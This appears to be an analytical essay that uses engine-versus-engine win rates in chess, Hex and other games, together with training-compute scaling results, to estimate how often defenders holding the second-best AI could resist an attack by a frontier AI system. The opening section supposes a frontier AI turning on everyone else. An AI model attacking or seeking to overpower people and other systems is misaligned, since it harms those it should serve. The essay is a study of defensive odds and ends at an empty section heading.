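# Win rates between unequal game engines as a model of conflict among AI systems

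## The question, and how a rating gap becomes a win rate

A game engine is a program that plays a board game such as chess, Go or Hex. Hobbyists, companies and research laboratories have matched engines against each other for decades, mostly to find out which is stronger, and the results form a very large record of what happens when a machine plays a somewhat better one. Some people who think about conflict involving advanced AI have begun to consult this record. They have in mind a scenario in which a frontier system (the most capable AI system at the time), or whoever controls it, turns on everyone else, who have only the next best system.

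If an attacker has the best AI and the defenders have the second best, how often do the defenders hold off the attack? People who have considered this question disagree. If the defenders usually succeed, AI systems slightly behind the frontier offer real protection against one that goes wrong, but if they almost never do, even a small lead is nearly decisive.

Calling an engine "second best" gives its rank but not how far it trails the best. The Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL), a volunteer project, include a list for a chess variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) puts an engine named Reckless first on that list, 8 rating points above Stockfish, the free engine that has dominated computer chess since 2020. Each rating has an error margin of 8 or 9 points. With an 8-point lead, the stronger engine's expected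 score is about 51 out of 100 games, counting each draw as half a win. Leorik, in 55th place, trailed Reckless by 433 points, which gives Reckless an expected score of about 92 out of 100 against it.

### Why engines, and why not people against engines

Engines suit the question partly because they play a great many games. CEGT, another rating list, had passed 2.1 million games at a single time control when Schüle (2026) announced its March ratings, and volunteers testing changes to Stockfish have run more than ten billion. With that many games, testers can measure each engine's strength to within about ten points, which is far more precise than anyone can manage for armies or intelligence services. Because both sides are machines, testers can also replay the same match under the same conditions as often as they can pay for the electricity.

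Games also involve some chance. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) discusses contests that reward rank alone, such as a government contract that goes to whichever model performs best. Without chance, the frontier system wins every time, however small its lead. If luck also affects the results, the second-best system can sometimes win, and a win rate is the natural way to express how often.

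The famous contests between a person and a machine represent a conflict between AI and unaided people, where the gap in strength is many times wider than the gap between neighbouring engines. As Fogelson and colleagues point out, a cheap smartphone can now beat a world champion, so a human loses to both the best engine and the second-best. We can learn almost nothing from those losses about how the two engines would do against each other.

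Both players in chess do the same job with the same pieces, so one scale can measure both, but attack and defence in the real world may be different jobs. Fogelson and colleagues note that a model that gets better at finding software vulnerabilities may help attackers, while a different model that gets better at writing patches may help defenders. There may be no single scale that ranks the two.

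### From a rating gap to an expected score

Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physicist and chess master, devised the rating system that carries his name. Its central quantity is the expected score, the average number of points per game with a win counting 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

The formula uses only the difference between the ratings, called the Elo gap. The level of a single rating is meaningful only within the pool of players that produced it. For example, the same Stockfish version is rated 4093 on one of the CCRL lists that Banks published and 3829 on another.

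There is a second way to write the same prediction, and it is the more useful one when the talk turns to resources. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, set it out as follows. Give each player a positive number γ, its playing strength. Then

E_A = γA / (γA + γB)

and the rating is 400·log10 γ plus a constant. (Statisticians know this as the Bradley–Terry model.) Doubling every player's γ would raise all ratings by the same amount and change no prediction, so only ratios of strength matter. Fogelson and colleagues offer a picture that they credit to Toby Ord: each player holds γ lottery tickets, and one random draw from the pooled tickets decides the game.

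Because the rating is a logarithm, gaps add where strength ratios multiply. Every 400 points is another factor of ten.

| Elo gap | Strength ratio | Expected score of the stronger side | Expected score of the weaker side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.33 | 57% | 43% |
| 100 | 1.78 | 64% | 36% |
| 200 | 3.16 | 76% | 24% |
| 400 | 10 | 91% | 9% |
| 800 | 100 | 99% | 1% |

The two formulas also show why matches against humans reveal so little about the gap between engines. Suppose a human has strength 1, one engine 1,000 and another 10,000. Ignoring draws, the human beats the first engine about once in a thousand games and the second about once in ten thousand. Nobody would notice the difference without playing for years, yet the stronger engine wins 91% of its games against the weaker one. Because win rates are capped at 100% and strength is not, two engines can have almost the same win rate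 against humans even when one is much stronger than the other.

Berg's *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* compares the formula with the results of about 2.1 million games between strong human players and nearly 100,000 games between engines rated above 2,900. The formula fit both sets well. Among humans, the weaker player did slightly better than predicted when the rating gap was wide. Among engines, the stronger one gained an extra 0.021 to 0.025 points per game for each standard deviation of rating gap, a small correction in the attacker's favour.

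Berg also found that moving first is worth about 39 rating points between engines. This is as large as many of the gaps people want to measure, so each side plays both colours in engine matches.

### Winning, scoring and not losing

An expected score of 75% can come from different mixes of wins, draws and losses. The stronger side might win 75 games in 100 and lose 25, or it might win 50, draw 50 and lose none. The formula gives a rating gap of about 191 points in both cases. The difference matters if the weaker side is defending, because it loses 75 games in the first case and only 50 in the second, though in the second it never wins.

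Three measures distinguish such cases. The win rate is the share of all games, including draws, that a side wins. The expected score, which Elo ratings track, counts a draw as half a win. The non-loss rate is the share of games that the weaker side wins or draws. An attacker who must overthrow an opponent needs wins, but a draw may be enough for a defender who only has to survive, so the non-loss rate is the relevant measure for that defender.

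In human chess the three differ less. *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (Milvang, 2024) uses 7.7 million games registered with FIDE, the international chess federation. When a player rated 2500 had the white pieces against one rated 2300, White won 69.3% of the games, drew 17.3% and lost 13.4%. White's expected score was therefore 78%, close to the 76% that the Elo formula gives for a 200-point gap, with a little extra for moving first. The weaker player avoided defeat in about 31% of games and won a fair share of those.

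But draws become more common as play improves. In Milvang's data, 22% of games were drawn when the two players' ratings averaged about 1800, and 40% when they averaged about 2400. Berg found that equally rated engines drew between 46% and 84% of their games, with higher-rated pairs drawing more. A score is therefore least informative about wins and losses when the players are engines.

### Putting draws into the formula

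The Elo formula leaves the draw rate open. In 1970 the statistician Roger Davidson filled the gap with a model that adds one number, ν (the Greek letter nu), for how prone the game is to draws. In the language of the lottery, A still holds γA tickets and B holds γB, and there is now a third batch marked "draw", whose size is ν·√(γA·γB). With T standing for the total, γA + γB + ν·√(γA·γB), the probabilities are:

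- A wins: γA / T
- draw: ν·√(γA·γB) / T
- B wins: γB / T

Because of the square root, doubling both strengths also doubles the number of draw tickets, so every probability stays the same. The square root also makes draws most likely between equals, as *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (2019) notes. When ν is zero, there are no draws and the model reduces to the plain strength formula. In practice, analysts estimate ν and the strengths together from game results, as *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) describes.

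For two equal players the draw rate is ν/(2 + ν). With ν = 18, they draw 18 games in 20, or 90%, which is somewhat above the top of Berg's range, whose engines stopped at a rating of 3,496. If one side is ten times as strong as the other (γA = 10 and γB = 1), the stronger side has 10 tickets, the weaker side has 1, and the draw has 18·√10, or about 56.9, for a total of about 67.9. The stronger side wins 14.7% of games, draws 83.8% and loses 1.5%. Its expected score is 14.7% plus half of 83.8%, or 56.6%, which corresponds to an Elo gap of about 46 points.

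Without draws, the same ten-to-one strength ratio would give the stronger side 91% of the games and a rating gap of 400 points. The table keeps that ratio fixed and changes only the game's tendency to end in a draw. Its third row matches the highest draw rate that Berg found between equal engines.

| ν | Draws between equals | Stronger side wins | Draws | Weaker side wins | Expected score of the stronger side | Equivalent Elo gap |
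|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 90.9% | 0% | 9.1% | 90.9% | 400 |
| 2 | 50% | 57.7% | 36.5% | 5.8% | 76.0% | 200 |
| 10.5 | 84% | 22.6% | 75.1% | 2.3% | 60.2% | 72 |
| 18 | 90% | 14.7% | 83.8% | 1.5% | 56.6% | 46 |

A gap of 46 points sounds like near equality. It can conceal a ratio of ten wins to every loss.

When DeepMind tested its engine AlphaZero against Stockfish 8 from twelve popular openings, AlphaZero won 290 games, drew 886 and lost 24. It scored 61% of the points, which corresponds to a rating gap of only about 78 Elo. AlphaZero won twelve games for every one it lost, but Stockfish still avoided defeat in about three-quarters of the games.

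The row with ν = 2 matters because the ordinary rule for updating Elo ratings, which has no separate setting for draws, implicitly assumes that value, as *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm* (2019) shows. Edwards (2025), in *Drawn Games and Tied Pools*, explains that with ν = 2 each game behaves like two small contests without draws, where winning both counts as a win and winning one each counts as a draw. Half the games between equal players are then draws. This describes strong human chess fairly well but top engines poorly, so converting an engine's rating to a win rate as if it were a human's gives the wrong result.

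The size of the error depends on the measure, because frequent drawing helps a weaker defender who needs to survive but hurts one who needs to win. At the same 200-point gap, now with ν = 18, the weaker side draws about 48% of games, so its non-loss rate is well above the 31% in Milvang's human example. But its chance of winning falls to about one game in 740, whereas the weaker human won more than one in eight.

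A draw may not amount to survival if the game is then replayed. Edwards studies a contest held in Paris in 1821, when chess players treated a draw as inconclusive and played again. If the players replay every draw until somebody wins, the stronger side's chance of winning is its single-game win rate divided by the share of games that do not end in draws. In the worked example that is 14.7 divided by 16.2, or 91%, which restores the ten-to-one ratio after about six games on average. The defender's 85% non-loss rate applies to one game, so it does not hold against an attacker who loses nothing by failing and can try again tomorrow.

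There is a reasonable objection to calling the stronger side "ten times as strong". The statistician H. A. David questioned Davidson's model because, for two players in isolation, the estimated strength ratio is just wins divided by losses, however many games are drawn. Edwards gives the example of two matches of 72 games. In one, A wins 48 and B wins 24. In the other, A wins 32, B wins 8 and they draw 32. Both matches finish 48 to 24 on points, yet the model's strength ratio is 2 for the first and 4 for the second. The objection is that a long string of draws is evidence that the two players are close. Edwards would estimate strength from points alone and fit the tendency to draw afterwards. By that method, the strength ratio in the worked example is 1.3 to 1.

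Edwards's convention seems better for ranking tournament entrants, and published Elo gaps follow it in spirit, since they are based on points. It would be a mistake to use "close" in the same sense when discussing conflict, because a defender's prospects depend on the percentages of wins and losses and on what follows a draw. Those percentages are the same under both conventions, at 14.7% wins and 1.5% losses.

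## What engine tournaments show

The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), which has run since 2010, sets the best chess engine against the second best once or twice a year. Engines work their way up through divisions, and the top two in the highest division play a 100-game final.

Each engine has two hours per game plus 12 seconds for every move. The median game in the Season 27 superfinal lasted 4 hours 25 minutes and about 79 moves, according to *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025) on the spectator's blog My TCEC Experience. The organisers run all the engines on their own computers. Programmers may update an engine between stages, so "Stockfish" is a slightly different program each season.

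### Why the organisers unbalance the openings

Top chess engines usually draw when a game starts from a level position. In the 2015 final of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), Komodo beat Stockfish with 9 wins, 2 losses and 89 draws. In a 2021 TCEC final played with a shuffled back row, Komodo's successor, KomodoDragon, beat Stockfish with 2 wins, 1 loss and 47 draws, which is very weak evidence that it was the better engine.

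The organisers therefore start games from positions that already favour one side, usually White. Jeroen Noomen, an opening specialist, chooses the first moves, and the engines then take over. To keep the match fair, the engines play each opening twice, swapping sides for the second game. These two games are called a game pair, and the engine that scores more points across them wins the pair.

In games 91 and 92 of season 28, for example, Stockfish and the neural-network engine Leela Chess Zero each played White once from the same sideline of the Old Benoni, an opening in which Black challenges White's centre from the flank. With Leela as White, the engines locked most of the board with pawns and shuffled their pieces until the game was drawn under the rules. With Stockfish as White, the centre locked again, but Stockfish got a pawn through and won. Only Stockfish won with White, the better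 side in this opening, so it took the pair by 1.5 points to 0.5.

An opening separates the engines only if its imbalance is about the right size. If White's advantage is too small, both games are drawn, and if it is too large, each engine wins its game as White. *Stockfish with a solid lead at the TCEC Superfinal halfway mark*, from Chessdom, the news site that organises the championship, lists the first 50 games of the season 29 final between Stockfish and Reckless. White won both games in ten of the 25 openings, Black won both in one, and five openings produced two draws. One engine outscored the other in only the remaining nine openings, and Stockfish did so in eight of them.

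The same list shows how much the starting position mattered. If we count Black as the favoured side in the opening where Black won twice, and White in all the others, the results are:

| Engine playing the favoured side | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 19 | 6 | 0 |
| Reckless | 12 | 13 | 0 |

Neither engine lost a game from the better side. Stockfish was about 50 Elo points stronger over those games, but it never won from a bad opening. Its extra strength made it better at winning from good positions and drawing from bad ones. It drew 13 of its 25 games from the worse side, while Reckless drew 6.

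Reckless avoided defeat in 31 of the final's 50 games, or 62%. It did so in all 25 games from the better side but only 6 of 25 from the worse side. If an attacker can choose when and where to attack, the defender may always be on the worse side, so the 62% figure may overstate its odds.

Unbalanced openings also increase the number of wins on both sides. *Useful data*, a page from the Stockfish project's wiki, reports 50,000 fast games between two copies of Stockfish 17.1, identical except that only one could consult tables of solved endgames. The openings gave one side an advantage of roughly a pawn. The copies finished about one Elo point apart, within the margin of error, but only 45% of the games were draws and each copy won about 27%. Depending on the openings, an engine can evidently win that share of its games against an equal opponent, or almost none.

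### Ten finals

Chessdom publishes the result of every final that Stockfish has won. The ten most recent are below, with each score converted to a rating gap using the Elo formula.

| Season | Runner-up | Stockfish wins | Draws | Stockfish losses | Elo gap | Runner-up's non-loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (2020–21) | Leela | 14 | 78 | 8 | 21 | 86% |
| 21 (2021) | Leela | 19 | 74 | 7 | 42 | 81% |
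| 22 (2022) | KomodoDragon | 28 | 63 | 9 | 67 | 72% |
| 23 (2022) | Leela | 27 | 63 | 10 | 60 | 73% |
| 24 (2023) | Leela | 20 | 64 | 16 | 14 | 80% |
| 25 (2023) | Leela | 27 | 50 | 23 | 14 | 73% |
| 26 (2024) | Leela | 31 | 52 | 17 | 49 | 69% |
| 27 (2024–25) | Leela | 35 | 47 | 18 | 60 | 65% |
| 28 (2025) | Leela | 36 | 43 | 21 | 53 | 64% |
| 29 (2026) | Reckless | 41 | 36 | 23 | 63 | 59% |

Draws have become much rarer, falling from 81 in the season 14 final, which ended in early 2019, to 36 in the season 29 final. Berg found that stronger engines draw more often from comparable positions, so the fall almost certainly comes from sharper openings. In the draw model described earlier, the parameter ν fell from about 8.5 to about 1.2 between those two finals, so it reflects the organisers' choice of openings as well as the nature of chess.

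Stockfish beat Leela by 58.5 to 41.5 in both Season 23 and Season 27, a gap of about 60 Elo points. Leela won 10 games in the first match and 18 in the second, but it also lost eight more, so its non-loss rate fell from 73% to 65%. Leela's win rate rose because the openings had changed, so the increase is not evidence that the second-best engine was catching up.

The gaps are rough estimates because a final has only 50 pairs. The spread of results across pairs in season 28 is consistent with a true gap anywhere from about 20 to 85 points. The gaps of 53, 60 and 63 points in the last three seasons differ by much less than this margin of error.

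Stockfish has won twelve finals in a row, starting with season 18. Its winning scores ranged from 52 to 48, in seasons 24 and 25, up to 59.5 to 40.5. An edge of this size is hard to see in any one game, but luck tends to even out over a hundred games. The title changed hands in earlier seasons, when the two leading engines were even more closely matched. Stockfish won season 14 by a single point, and Leela won seasons 15 and 17.

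The lead usually builds up slowly. In season 26 the match looked competitive after the first few pairs, according to My TCEC Experience (2024). Stockfish then won six of the next 14 pairs without losing any. After Leela won a pair, Stockfish won eight of the next 20, again without a loss. Most of the pairs in both stretches were level, and Leela went for long periods without losing one.

In the finals, the runner-up avoided defeat in between 59% and 86% of individual games but lost all twelve matches. Which result better indicates how often the weaker side would hold out in a conflict depends on whether the conflict is more like one game or a hundred.

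### Counting pairs

Game pairs measure skill better than single games, because a win that comes only from a good opening usually cancels out when the engines swap sides. Chessprogramming wiki's *TCEC Season 19* gives pair results for that season, and the list of games above gives them for the first half of season 29. For season 28, My TCEC Experience's *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025) counts five pairs won by Leela and one that Stockfish won 2–0. Given the final margin of 15 wins, this means Stockfish won 19 pairs in total and 26 were level.

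| Final | Games won by runner-up | Pairs won by runner-up | Pairs won by Stockfish | Level pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Season 19 (Leela) | 9 | 1 | 10 | 39 |
| Season 28 (Leela) | 21 | 5 | 19 | 26 |
| Season 29, first half (Reckless) | 12 | 1 | 8 | 16 |

When the engines play each opening twice, swapping sides, Stockfish matches most of the runner-up's wins. Reckless won 12 games in the first half of its final, but Stockfish won from the same side of the same opening in 11 of those cases. KomodoDragon did worse in season 22. It won nine games, but Chessdom's *Stockfish wins the TCEC Season 22 Superfinal by 19 points* reports that it won no pairs.

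Counting only the pairs that had a winner also makes the stronger engine's advantage look larger. In season 28, Stockfish scored 57.5% of the points but won 19 of the 24 such pairs, or 79%. If level pairs are included, a defender in the weaker engine's position that needed only to avoid losing a pair would have succeeded 62% of the time.

Season 19 also shows why sharper openings help reveal a gap in strength. The scores were level as late as game 51. The openings then became more unbalanced, and Stockfish was better than Leela at converting superior positions into wins. Stockfish won the match 54.5 to 45.5.

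### Leela's losses on time

Two of Stockfish's 36 wins in season 28 came from Leela running out of time rather than from better play. In game 26, this happened when both engines judged the position to be nearly equal. My TCEC Experience's *Season 28 superfinal games 41-50* (2025) describes the same failure in game 43, after a long stretch of shuffling pieces in a drawn position. The blog's author suspects a bug in how Leela managed its time.

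If both games had been draws, Stockfish would have won 34 games and lost 21, and the gap would have been about 45 points instead of 53. The bug therefore widened the gap by about 8 points, about as much as some of the differences in strength that testers spend months measuring.

These were operational failures. Leela could have held the position but lost because the program around it did not deliver a move. Such failures are not inherent to the weaker side. Stockfish lost games on time in the 2015 season because of faulty code, and the season 27 final had no crashes. A rating counts a loss on time like any other loss, so an Elo gap reflects the reliability of the whole system as well as the quality of its play.

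### Stockfish against its own earlier versions

A TCEC final compares engines from different teams, which may have different strengths and weaknesses. The Stockfish project provides a cleaner comparison with each release by playing the new version against an older one and publishing the result. These tests closely resemble a conflict in which the defender has last year's version of the attacker's system.

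The Stockfish project's announcement of each release since version 16 gives an Elo gain and a ratio of game pairs won to game pairs lost. The figures for version 12, which introduced a neural network for judging positions, come from Doggers's *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*.

| New version | Opponent | Elo gain | Pairs won for each pair lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 12 | Stockfish 11 | about 130 | at least 10 |
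| Stockfish 16 | Stockfish 15 | up to 50 | up to 12 |
| Stockfish 17 | Stockfish 16 | up to 46 | up to 4.5 |
| Stockfish 17.1 | Stockfish 17 | up to 20 | close to 2 |
| Stockfish 18 | Stockfish 17 | up to 46 | 4 |
| Stockfish 19 | Stockfish 18 | up to 44 | more than 3 |

Version 19, released in September 2026, was rated 44 Elo points above the previous version. That gap corresponds to an expected score of about 56%, yet version 19 won at least three-quarters of the game pairs that had a winner.

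Releases with similar Elo gains can have very different pair ratios. Versions 16 and 19 gained about the same amount, but version 16 won up to twelve pairs for each one it lost, while version 19 won only a little over three. If both figures for each release came from the same test, and neither side ever won a pair 2–0, then version 15 would have won about 3% of its pairs against version 16, and version 18 would have won up to 13% against version 19. The share of level pairs would have fallen from about two-thirds to half. Sharper openings or shorter thinking times would produce a change like this without changing the rating gap.

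With a gap of about 45 points, then, the weaker engine may almost never come out ahead over a pair of games, or it may do so about one time in eight.

### What happens from balanced openings

The best-known match between engines used the normal starting position. In December 2017, DeepMind reported that AlphaZero, which had learned chess by playing against itself, had played 100 games against Stockfish 8. AlphaZero won 28 games and lost none, but Stockfish drew the other 72. AlphaZero's score of 64% corresponds to a rating gap of about 100 Elo points.

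In the longer match from popular openings, described earlier, Stockfish won a few games but again avoided losing mainly by drawing. Both programs are now far weaker than the best engines, but the weaker engine in a match still avoids losing mainly by drawing.

In January 2020, Next Chess Move, a site that tests successive versions of Stockfish, ran 20,000 games between two versions separated by a larger gap, about 286 Elo points, using a standard set of roughly level openings. The weaker version won 340 games, drew 5,791 and lost 13,869. It avoided defeat in 31% of games but won only 1.7%. Its overall score was 16%, which matches the Elo formula's expected score for that gap, and nearly all of it came from half-points for draws.

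Balanced openings can also hide most of the difference between two engines. SCCT (2026), a hobbyist's testing site, ran a tournament in February with carefully chosen strong openings. Stockfish 18 drew 73% of its games and finished only 3 rating points above Stockfish 17, with a 5-point margin of error on each rating. The Stockfish project had measured a gap of up to 46 points between the same two versions.

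SCCT also rated the versions by their results against a whole field of engines, while the project played them against each other. Still, the openings probably explain much of the discrepancy. From a level position, either version can make small inaccuracies and still draw. An unbalanced position may be close enough to a loss that a slightly better move changes the result.

It is hard to say how much a given lead in strength is worth in general, because that depends on the starting position. The second-best system can match the best for a long time when the position leaves plenty of room for error, but the same lead may decide a contest that starts close to the point where one side is winning. Tournament organisers look for these closely poised positions because they want a winner, so their win rates probably overstate what a small lead achieves from a typical position.

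### Selected opponents, unequal hardware and fixed stakes

TCEC finals almost always involve engines close in strength, because the qualifying rounds select the two best, so the results are little guide to how a defender ranked tenth would fare. Chessdom's *Reckless breaks a duopoly in a historic computer chess shake-up* reports that in the top division of season 29, Stockfish scored 35 points, Reckless 34 and Leela 31, while the last engine had 21. Chessdom's *Stockfish wins TCEC Premier Division, the Superfinal starts on Sunday* reports that Stockfish scored 36.5 points from 56 games in season 28. That score puts it about 109 Elo points above the average of its opponents, roughly twice the gap in the final that followed.

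The runner-up may not be the engine best able to resist the champion. Uski (2026) noted in *TCEC S29 Superfinal* that Leela scored 50% against Stockfish in the season 29 qualifying games. Leela missed the final because it did less well against the rest of the field. Another forum member, Uri Blass, replied that those games were too few to count, but he found that Leela had scored more in each of its recent finals than the 41 points Reckless managed. A coalition choosing a defender would want the system that does best against the attacker, and a league table does not identify that system.

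Hardware further complicates the comparison, because Stockfish runs on ordinary processors and Leela on graphics processors, and there is no agreed way to give the two equal computing power. In the thread that Uski started, Graham Banks of the CCRL rating list complained that giving Leela so much graphics power was "like tying a rocket to a horse". AlphaZero's match against Stockfish had the same problem, since AlphaZero ran on Google's specialised chips and Stockfish on ordinary ones. Hardware may explain some of the gap between the engines in each case.

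TCEC's computers are also far more powerful than most people's, so its results might not hold elsewhere. In *Stockfish vs Reckless (TCEC Season 29 Replay)*, Kovaci tested the season 29 openings on an ordinary desktop PC, with three minutes per game plus two seconds a move, and included several other engines. After 46 rounds, Stockfish 18 was about 45 points above Reckless 0.9.0. This gap is close to the 63 points that TCEC found, although the engine versions differed from those in the final and the standings were provisional.

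A change in format can affect results more than a change of computer. Reckless narrowly led Stockfish on the CCRL list for shuffled chess months after losing the final by 18 points. TCEC also holds shorter tournaments in which many engines meet and the highest total score wins. Stockfish won five of the first nine, though it lost no 100-game final in those years. Chessdom's *Stockfish dominates TCEC Superfinal, wins the title for the 18th time* also describes how much results vary between events. A system can fail without losing if the rules reward defeating opponents. In 2017 Stockfish lost no games in a qualifying stage but missed the final because it had drawn too often with weaker engines.

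The rules also limit what a stronger engine can do with its strength. Only 19% of the games in the season 27 final ended in checkmate. The organisers stopped most of the others, either because both engines evaluated the position as level or because tables of solved endgames gave the result. Every win is worth one point, and the loser starts the next game with all its pieces and a full clock. Stockfish cannot take over Leela's computer after winning game 1 and use it in game 2. In a real conflict, the winner of an early round might gain resources in this way, which would change the two sides' relative strength in later rounds.

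## What self-play ladders show about training and computing power

A tournament final measures the gap between two engines but cannot separate its causes. Stockfish and Leela, for example, differ in design, hardware and how much work volunteers have put into them. Researchers who train their own game programs can change one thing at a time. Several have varied the amount of computation used in training (training compute) and measured how many more games the program wins as a result. Their results could help compare a frontier AI system with the next best one, because a developer's spending on compute may be easier to estimate than the ability of its system.

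### How a ladder works

Most of these experiments use AlphaZero's method. A neural network estimates who is winning in a position and picks out promising moves. A search then follows those moves further ahead and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice. The program plays itself using this search, and the network learns to predict the search's choices and the results of the games. A better network makes the search stronger, so repeating the cycle can take the program from random play to superhuman level.

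To build a self-play ladder, the trainer saves copies of one program's network at intervals during training, plays them against each other, and finds the ratings that best fit the results. The middle versions are needed because the top and bottom are too far apart in strength to compare directly. When Neumann and Gros rated their Connect Four programs only by games against a perfect player, several programs never won and received a rating of minus infinity. On a ladder, the distance from bottom to top is the sum of smaller gaps, each narrow enough for the weaker version to win sometimes.

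Adding up the gaps assumes that strength is consistent across opponents. If A is 100 points better than B, and B is 100 points better than C, then A should score against C as if it were 200 points better. This assumption fails completely in rock-paper-scissors and may fail slightly in real games.

Many ladders use games with few or no draws, which makes small differences in skill much easier to detect. Without draws, a player twice as strong as its opponent wins two games in three, and about 30 games are enough to distinguish its lead from chance. If equal players would draw 90% of the time, as in the earlier worked example, the same player wins 7% of games, loses 3.5% and draws the rest. A tester would then need about 340 games to be equally sure which player was better.

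### Hex

In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and each tries to connect its own two sides. One of them always succeeds, so the weaker side can't avoid losing by drawing, the way the weaker chess engines did. Its non-loss rate is therefore the same as its win rate.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks ranged from one layer with a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons each. Jones saved 2,800 copies throughout the training runs and played them against each other. Each pair played 1,024 games, with each copy moving first in half of them. The networks were so small that two consumer graphics cards played all of the games, about 700 million, in about 100 hours of processor time.

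An existing program called MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. Jones set its rating to zero, so every other rating shows how far a copy falls short of perfect play.

For each board size, Jones then found the highest rating that any copy had reached with a given amount of training compute. With very little compute, even the best copies played no better than random. Past a certain point, ratings rose steadily with compute until they levelled off at perfect play. During that rise, each tenfold increase in compute added about 500 rating points on all seven board sizes.

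A win rate for any ratio of compute follows from this slope. If A has C_A units of training compute and B has C_B, then

rating gap = 500·log10(C_A/C_B)

The odds of A winning are 10^(gap/400), as in the Elo formula, so

odds = (C_A/C_B)^(500/400) = (C_A/C_B)^1.25

The power in this formula is the decisiveness exponent, m. At 1.25, doubling the compute multiplies the odds by about 2.4.

| Ratio of training compute | Odds for the side with more compute | Its win rate | Win rate if m were exactly 1 |
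|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.4 to 1 | 70% | 67% |
| 4 | 5.7 to 1 | 85% | 80% |
| 10 | 17.8 to 1 | 95% | 91% |
| 100 | 316 to 1 | 99.7% | 99% |

A defender with half the attacker's training compute would win about three games in ten. A defender with a tenth of the attacker's compute would win about one in 19.

The last column comes from a model that Jones credits to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and whoever draws the highest number wins. If one player draws two numbers and the other draws one, each of the three numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so the player with twice the compute wins exactly two thirds of the time. This is the lottery described earlier, with one ticket for each unit of compute.

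According to Jones, a Hex program with twice its opponent's compute wins about two thirds of games. He suggests that each program might act as if it had a pool of strategies proportional to its compute, and that whichever picks the better strategy wins. But he treats the match between this model and the Hex results as a coincidence until somebody finds it in other games.

The resemblance is also looser than "two thirds" suggests. The random-number model implies a slope of 400 points per tenfold increase in compute, but Jones's fitted slope was 510 before rounding, and a second way of rating the programs, discussed below, gave 600. The difference hardly matters for a doubling of compute, but with 100 times less compute the weaker side would win one game in 101 under the model and one in 317 at Jones's rounded slope of 500.

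All these figures compare the best programs that Jones found at each level of compute. A network that is the wrong size or trains for too long can use the same compute and be much weaker. The formula therefore applies to two developers who both use their compute well.

### When extra compute stops helping

The best Hex programs won half their games against MoHex over 128 games. With perfect play, the first player in Hex wins, so two perfect players win one game each when they swap sides. A program with 100 times the compute needed for perfect play would still win only half its games against a program with just enough.

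On the 9×9 board, one consumer graphics card could train a program to within 50 points of perfect play in about three hours. Each extra row and column multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about seven, and the compute needed to play better than random by about four. On larger boards, extra compute therefore wins games over a wider range of amounts of compute.

A lead in compute might likewise help little in a conflict over something simple enough for both sides to do almost perfectly. It would help more in a conflict with a lot of room for better play, which is the kind most people who worry about a frontier attacker have in mind.

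### Training longer or thinking longer

A program also uses compute while it plays. Jones's programs normally examined 64 positions before each move, but he tested some of the 9×9 programs with searches of 1 to 512 positions. A program with ten times the training compute could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the compute per move.

The same trade-off between training and search should help a defender whose system had less training. If the attacker's system had ten times the training compute, the defender could make up the difference by using about 15 times as much compute on each move. But each program's gains from longer searches eventually flattened out, so a defender with a very poor network could not catch up through search alone.

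Jones had thought of compute during play as much "cheaper" than compute during training, so he was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. He explains that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to prepare the network for every position it might meet. A defender that knows where an attack will come could therefore concentrate its computation there. If it had to guard many places at once, it would need extra computation for each of them, while the attacker would have needed to train only once.

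### Connect Four and Pentago

A lead in compute counted for much less in the next two games studied. Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero-style programs to play Connect Four, in which players try to line up four discs, and Pentago, in which players twist a quarter of the board after each move and try to line up five marbles. They rated 1,326 programs for Connect Four and 714 for Pentago. They repeated each training run six times from different random starting points, which makes it less likely that a few lucky runs produced the pattern.

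Playing strength again rose as a power of training compute, but the exponent was only 0.55 in both games, or about 220 rating points per tenfold increase in compute. That is less than half the slope in Hex. Both games can end in a draw, so the formula predicts expected scores, not win rates.

| Ratio of training compute | Weaker side's win rate in Hex (m = 1.25) | Weaker side's expected score in Connect Four and Pentago (m = 0.55) |
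|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 41% |
| 4 | 15% | 32% |
| 10 | 5% | 22% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 7% |

With a tenth of its opponent's compute, the weaker side scores about four times as well in Connect Four or Pentago as in Hex. With a hundredth, it scores more than twenty times as well.

Neumann and Gros could not explain why their exponent was so much lower than the one for Hex, which they put at about 1.3. Differences between the games may explain the gap. The networks may also matter, since Jones varied both the depth and the width of his, while Neumann and Gros varied only the width. They avoided tuning their training settings to each game and expect that better settings could change the exponents. They are most confident that strength follows a power law.

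Neumann and Gros also tried Oware, a game in which players move seeds around a row of pits and capture them. Its exponent was 0.37, which gives the weaker side 30% of the points with a tenth of the compute, but this figure is unreliable because the largest networks trained badly. They estimate from other researchers' results that strength in simulated football between humanoid players rose with roughly the square root of the amount of training data, an exponent of about 0.5.

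With a tenfold lead, the stronger side's expected score ranges from 70% to 95%, depending on which game is the model. A defender can plan on holding out fairly often with a score of 30%, but not with 5%. No one has measured where a conflict between AI systems would fall in this range, and the exponents from board games give no reason to prefer either end.

The exponent, and so the lead that a given ratio of compute produces, also depends partly on how randomly the programs choose their moves. Without some randomness, two fixed programs would play the same game every time, so Neumann and Gros made theirs occasionally pick a move other than their first choice. They kept this randomness low because more would have narrowed the rating gaps. A real conflict has its own sources of chance, such as bad information and failing equipment, which nobody can set to a chosen level.

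### Bigger networks

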